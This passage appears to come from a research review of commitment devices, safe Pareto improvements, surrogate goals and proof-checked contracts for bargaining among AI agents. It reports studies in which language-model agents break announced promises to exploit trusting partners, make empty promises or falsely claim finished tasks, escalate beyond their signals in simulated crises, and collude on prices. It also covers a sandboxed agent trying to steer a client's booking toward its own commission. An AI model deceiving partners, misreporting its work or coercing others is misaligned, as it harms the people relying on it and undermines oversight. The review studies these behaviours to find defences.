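Agents that can't be sure of reaching a deal may still be able to limit the damage if they fail. In 2022 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. One of DiGiovanni's examples is a simulated conflict. Suppose agents with incompatible demands fight over the 100 units, each has an even chance of winning, and each loses 50 units by fighting. A fight is then worth 0 to each on average, as in the table. The agents could instead commit to bargain exactly as before but, if their demands clash, to simulate the fight and give the 100 units to the simulated winner. A clash is then worth 50 to each on average. If each agent still commits a fifth of the time, its expected payoff rises from 48 to 50.

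This works only if the agents keep their demands the same. Once a clash is worth 50, an agent gets 10 more by committing than by staying flexible, whatever the other agent does. A flexible agent that had agreed to the simulation might then face a rival that always demanded 60, and it would get 40 instead of 48. An agent that foresaw this would refuse to take part. DiGiovanni's agenda therefore discusses a condition called participation independence, under which each agent demands what it would have demanded if the other had refused to take part.

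DiGiovanni and colleagues worked out when each agent would choose such an arrangement for itself. Their agents use renegotiating programs, each of which computes what would happen if both sides used their original programs. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, each follows its original program. A rival that demands more because it faces a renegotiating program forfeits the improvement, so an agent loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate, as long as it is certain that others won't punish it for this.

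The two programs might propose different improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. In the paper's solution, each program offers a set of outcomes, including some that leave the other side no better off than if it had given in completely. Those outcomes give the other side no reason to hold out for more. Under the paper's assumptions, every agent then gets at least as much as it would from its least favourite efficient deal.

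This guarantee protects against catastrophic conflict but does little about ordinary waste, so its value depends on how bad conflict is. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues give the example of two nations dividing a territory worth 100, where a war would leave each 50 worse off. A nation that surrenders the whole territory gets 0, so the guarantee spares both nations a loss of 50. But in the 100-unit example, a clash is already worth 0, so the guarantee adds nothing if the agents can split the units in any proportion.

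Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. Suppose a company's agent genuinely cares about a worthless digital token, and gives in to threats against the token exactly as often as to threats against the company's data. If the token is slightly easier to destroy than the data, an extortionist will threaten the token. Extortion is about as profitable as before, but when the agent refuses to pay, the company loses only the token.

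### Commitments that others can check afterwards

A surrogate goal works only if the extortionist believes that the agent has it, which may require insight into how the agent makes decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied safe improvements that rely only on promises whose breach others could detect afterwards, so that courts or concern for reputation could enforce them. In their main example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. Each can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy.

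| | B announces | B sends navy |
|---|---|---|
| **A announces** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **A sends navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Each country writes its move on a piece of paper instead of carrying it out, and they reveal the papers together. They have already committed to what they will do after each combination of written moves, sometimes using a public lottery. They choose these actions so that a payoff of *v* in the original game becomes 0.6*v* + 2. If both write down an announcement, each now gets 3.2. If only one writes down a navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 2. If both write down navies, each gets −4. (The paper gives this last figure as −5.5, which doesn't fit its formula.) The extra value comes from claims to the full seaway, which neither country would make on its own but which can give the two a higher total.

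No outcome is worse for either country than before. The formula only rescales the payoffs, so each country should write down whatever it would otherwise have done. This avoids the problem that undermined graduated penalties, because neither country has a new reason to demand more.

The method doesn't help in the 100-unit example. Every outcome except the collision already shares out all 100 units, so the agents could improve only the collision, and that would change their incentives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, get round this by bringing in an outside investor. The agents first sell a security. They then each write down "flexible" or "commit" and divide the 100 units accordingly, but if both write "commit", the holder of the security gets all 100. An investor who expects this to happen 4 per cent of the time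 values the security at 4. If the agents sell it for that price and share the proceeds, each expects 50 instead of 48, and a collision is as unattractive as before. The investor must have no influence over the agents. The agents must also make no other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a collision more likely.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on random two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements much more common but tended to make it harder to agree on one. These improvements are safe only for the parties to the bargain. Two price-fixing sellers, for example, could use one to keep their cartel from collapsing into a price war.

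### Assumptions still in doubt

DiGiovanni's agenda questions several assumptions behind the result on renegotiating programs, including the assumption that the agents commit independently of each other. In practice, an agent might announce its commitment early to influence the other's choice. Unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the core argument still holds in that case, but the group has yet to check this precisely.

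Another assumption is that nobody bargains harder against agents that are willing to renegotiate. An agent might bargain harder if it reacts to crude information, such as whether the other side uses safe improvements at all, instead of reading the details of the other side's program. One of the published algorithms also offers a fallback outcome unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation, and the agenda calls for a revised version.

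The agents must also be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to commitments that nobody made, which is hard for agents that run on neural networks. Surrogate goals might avoid this requirement, since the other side might need to verify only that the agent has the surrogate goal. But they arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

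The order in which agents make commitments could matter a great deal. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe improvements by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers will rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, the AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests a narrow exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't possibly consult a human, but an AI could misjudge when the exception applies.

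## What prototypes and experiments show on the disputed points

Most of the arguments on both sides rest on theory about idealised agents, but researchers have also tested some commitment devices on language models, including in several studies published in 2026. The evidence is strongest on whether agents cooperate more when they have a device. There is less evidence on whether a device can bind an agent that nobody trusts, and almost none on whether devices also encourage threats and collusion.

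### Do agents cooperate more when they have a device?

Convincing evidence for commitment devices would show that the same agents do better on the same problem with a device than without one, and that the gain holds for current models from different makers doing realistic work. Tewolde and colleagues compared agents with and without devices, but only in simple games. They tested six models in four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player game in which each player can free-ride on the others, and a pricing game in which the player who names the lower price gains at the other's expense. They told each model to maximise its own points and tried every combination of models. Scores run from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates.

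| Mechanism | Average score | Score under selection pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with partners' past partners | 0.227 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Under repetition, the same players meet repeatedly. Under reputation, they change partners every round but can see how each new partner behaved before. Mediation lets players delegate their choice to a third party, which follows a published plan that depends on which other players have also delegated. Without a mechanism, there was little cooperation. Most of it came from GPT-4o, an older model that cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

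Each model first drafts a contract that attaches payments between the players to particular actions. For example, a contract might require a lone defector to pay 2 to the other player. The models then vote for as many drafts as they like, and the draft with the most approvals wins. If all the players accept it, they play the game under its terms. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent of the drafts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the other player did. A group needs only one good draft, which probably helps to explain why contracts did so well. The trust game was harder, and most models' drafts succeeded there only 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

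The selection figures come from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most. Without a mechanism, this competition drives out the one model that sometimes cooperates. With one, it drives out the models that use the mechanism badly, and cooperation becomes almost universal. But after selection, repeating the game works about as well as contracts and needs no commitment device. The advantage of contracts is therefore clearest for agents that don't expect to meet again.

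Reputation is the obvious alternative for such agents, and Hammond and colleagues favour it. All four mechanisms can in theory support full cooperation, but reputation's low scores are a reason not to rely on it yet. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that reputation does worse than contracts because contracts state the new incentives openly, whereas an agent has to work out what a partner's history implies. Tewolde also cautions that the experiment gave agents no way to agree on how to interpret those histories, so a better design might score higher.

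The experiment has two limitations. The software enforced contracts perfectly by moving the points automatically, so the experiment tested whether models could write and use good contracts, but not whether anyone could enforce them. The instruction to maximise points may also have made the models unusually selfish. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presented similar choices as realistic stories, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. In the prisoner's dilemma stories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 59 per cent, though both had almost always defected in the plain games. Mechanisms still improved outcomes by up to 31 per cent, and mediation again did well.

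Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested contracts in a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a four-by-four board, and stepping on a red or blue square uses up a chip of that colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, plus a few neutral ones. Only a player who reaches the far corner scores, getting 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over. In the main version, players can promise to supply the chips for each other's later moves, but nothing enforces these promises. The six models tested failed to keep 32 per cent of their promises on average, from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B, a small open model.

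The players could also negotiate a contract before the first move. A code contract listed particular squares and who would supply the chips for them, and the software transferred the chips automatically. With a natural-language contract, the negotiation was the contract, and a separate model read it every turn to decide whether it covered the proposed move. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both finished 79 per cent of the time with code contracts, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with natural-language contracts.

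That low figure is probably due to players with natural-language contracts making about half as many further deals, often because they reasoned that the contract already took care of things. They still had to trade, since the contracts usually covered only some of the chips they needed. Bad terms and bad judging don't explain the figure, because both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares and the judge made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves. A vague agreement can evidently be worse than none if it stops the parties from making the other deals they need.

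Code contracts helped most when payment came later. When players promised future payment, both finished in 60 per cent of all games without the contracts and 79 per cent with them. When players could swap chips on the spot, the contracts raised that share from 65 to 71 per cent. This fits the theory that a commitment device is most useful when one side has to perform first.

On unequal boards, only the red player could finish alone. Code contracts raised the blue player's average reward by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the red player's. This is encouraging for weaker parties, but Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have missed ways for the stronger player to profit, and more capable agents might find them.

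The CT-Bench models, which included GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, are no longer current. Each played only against a copy of itself, and all but one model played each board only once under each type of contract. The results are therefore better evidence that the form of a contract matters than evidence of how much today's agents would gain from one.

### Can a promise bind an agent nobody trusts?

A trial of a commitment device would have to test whether it holds when a capable agent benefits from breaking its promise and is trying to do so. The trial would have to count both successful breaches and how much honest work the device blocked, since a device that blocked everything would never allow a breach.

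Announcements without enforcement fail this test. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose its actual action in private. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game but broke 62 per cent in another. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6 per cent in its worst game. Where agents broke the most announcements, their private plans already included more than 90 per cent of the breaches, although a written plan may not reflect how a model decides.

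Agents that believed the others' announcements earned less. In one game, five diners split a bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal, but all do better if everyone orders a cheap one. A single Llama agent playing with four Claude agents tended to order the cheap meal when the Claude agents announced that they would, but the Claude agents then ordered the expensive one. The Llama agent averaged 0.02 points a round, and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played together, they stopped lying within a few rounds, but only because they began announcing truthfully that they would order the expensive meal. Their trust in each other rose, but their payoffs stayed the same.

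Agents also break promises without any intention to deceive. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises that an agent cannot keep, such as a promise to send a reminder tomorrow from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it. When four small open models had no suitable tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9 per cent of their replies contained an empty promise or a false claim to have done the task. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, was 4.4 per cent, though it was also the judge and so graded its own replies.

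*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents correctly identify who can release them from a promise. In a simulated office chat, an agent promised one person that it would do a task, and a colleague with no authority over the promise later told it not to. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the task in 83 per cent of these runs. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, often made the opposite mistake, doing the task in 69 per cent of runs even after the person who had asked for it cancelled. A written policy on who may cancel largely stopped the larger models from obeying bystanders. Keeping a ledger of promises helped most models remember cancellations, and using a ledger alongside the policy raised GPT-6 Luna's accuracy from 49 to 83 per cent.

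Better models and clearer instructions therefore make promises more reliable, but another firm's agent still has no way to be sure of them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a device that doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or competence. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. Before using a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the contract's terms will still hold whatever happens during the operation. The Airlock checks the proof, which is easy, and blocks the action if the proof fails. The untrusted agent does the harder work of finding the proof.

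The main example is a contract between a family's agent and a travel agency's agent. The agency's agent must arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. It may commit at most €2,000 including fees, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 payment for the agency. Both sides agree in advance on a model and a prompt for rating the hotels.

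The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking meets the terms, and the Airlock blocks it. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded answer. It then tries the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books a night there for €900. Any proof for a later booking must now show that the booking will cost no more than the remaining €1,100.

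Next, someone posing as the visa office emails the agent to ask for the passport. The agent is fooled and tries to send it, but the Airlock blocks the transfer because the address isn't the consulate's. The agent also tries to collect its payment early, but can't because the visa is still pending. Once it can prove that all three nights are booked and the visa granted, the Airlock releases the €300 without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass first, the family gets the €300 back.

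A smart contract controls what happens on a blockchain, whereas this device can also control emails, bookings and documents. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the terms hold even if the agent is malicious, if certain assumptions about the rest of the system are true. The parties must still trust the proof checker and the Airlock's software, though they can inspect the software and confirm that the Airlock is running it. They must also trust the descriptions of what each tool can do. For example, if a hotel could charge more than the amount on the booking, a valid proof would not protect the budget.

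Some problems with smart contracts also remain. A hotel could write its description to win a high rating from the model, much as a corrupt inspector could approve bad work. The terms may also be wrong. For example, a useless trip could satisfy a contract that required a flight and a hotel but not matching dates.

The travel session is a worked example, and Ciliberto and colleagues leave tests of the system's practical value to later work. Those tests would need to measure whether agents can find proofs in time and what resources this takes. The paper also covers only one agent under one contract. The contract protects both the family and the agency, but unlike the programs in Tennenholtz's theory, it does not let two agents make their actions depend on each other's commitments.

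### Do devices also increase threats, incompatible demands or collusion?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have directly tested whether commitment devices lead language-model agents to threaten each other more, lock in incompatible demands or collude. Tewolde says research on exploitation and collusion under such mechanisms is still in progress.

The cooperation results can't fill this gap, because contracts in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues needed every player's consent, whereas one party can make a threat or lock in a demand alone. Everyone affected by the outcome was also a player, so the results don't show how contracts affect outsiders. If two sellers used a contract to fix their prices in a game that left out the buyer, they would get a perfect score for cooperation.

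The CT-Bench negotiations involved some hard bargaining. In one type of contract, players could promise each other some of the points they would earn by finishing. When the stronger player on an unequal board made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it received an average of 7.4 more points under the contract than it gave away. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, this advantage averaged 12.9 points when the players could see each other's positions and 5.1 when they couldn't. This suggests that transparency, which in theory helps agents cooperate, can also help the stronger side get better terms. But the stronger player could not bind itself to walk away, so Wyse and colleagues did not test how much more it would have gained with a device that made its ultimatum credible.

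Language models seem to understand the strategic value of commitment. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85 per cent of games, Gemini in 71 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 62 per cent. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time. A model that builds credibility and then exceeds its signals might well use a commitment device for coercion, but these figures don't measure how crises differ with and without one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) addresses a remedy for threats rather than whether commitment devices cause them.

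A direct test would not be hard to build. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a game in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. Researchers could run this game without a commitment device, then let either player lock in a demand before seeing the other's, and finally allow only commitments that both players accept. If clashes became more common when players could commit alone, but not when both had to accept, that would support the warning about commitment races and suggest a solution. The earlier calculations for dividing 100 units, in which larger demands led to more frequent clashes, give a rough benchmark. A similar test for threats would let one player commit to destroying some of the other's tokens unless given a larger share.

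A test for collusion would need to include buyers and count their losses. Higher prices alone would not show that a commitment device was sustaining a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that agents may keep prices high because they misread the market, whereas sellers in a real cartel would punish anyone who undercut them. An experimenter could therefore force one seller to cut its price and compare how the others respond with and without an enforceable agreement among the sellers.

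Some evidence suggests that enforcement can also reduce collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes one study in which agents colluded less when they had to put down deposits that they would lose if caught being dishonest. In another, an enforced rule against collusion worked in a simulated market where telling the agents not to collude was unreliable. A device's effect probably depends on who controls it and which agreements it will enforce. To guard against threats and harmful coordination, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure before an Airlock enforces certain kinds of contract.
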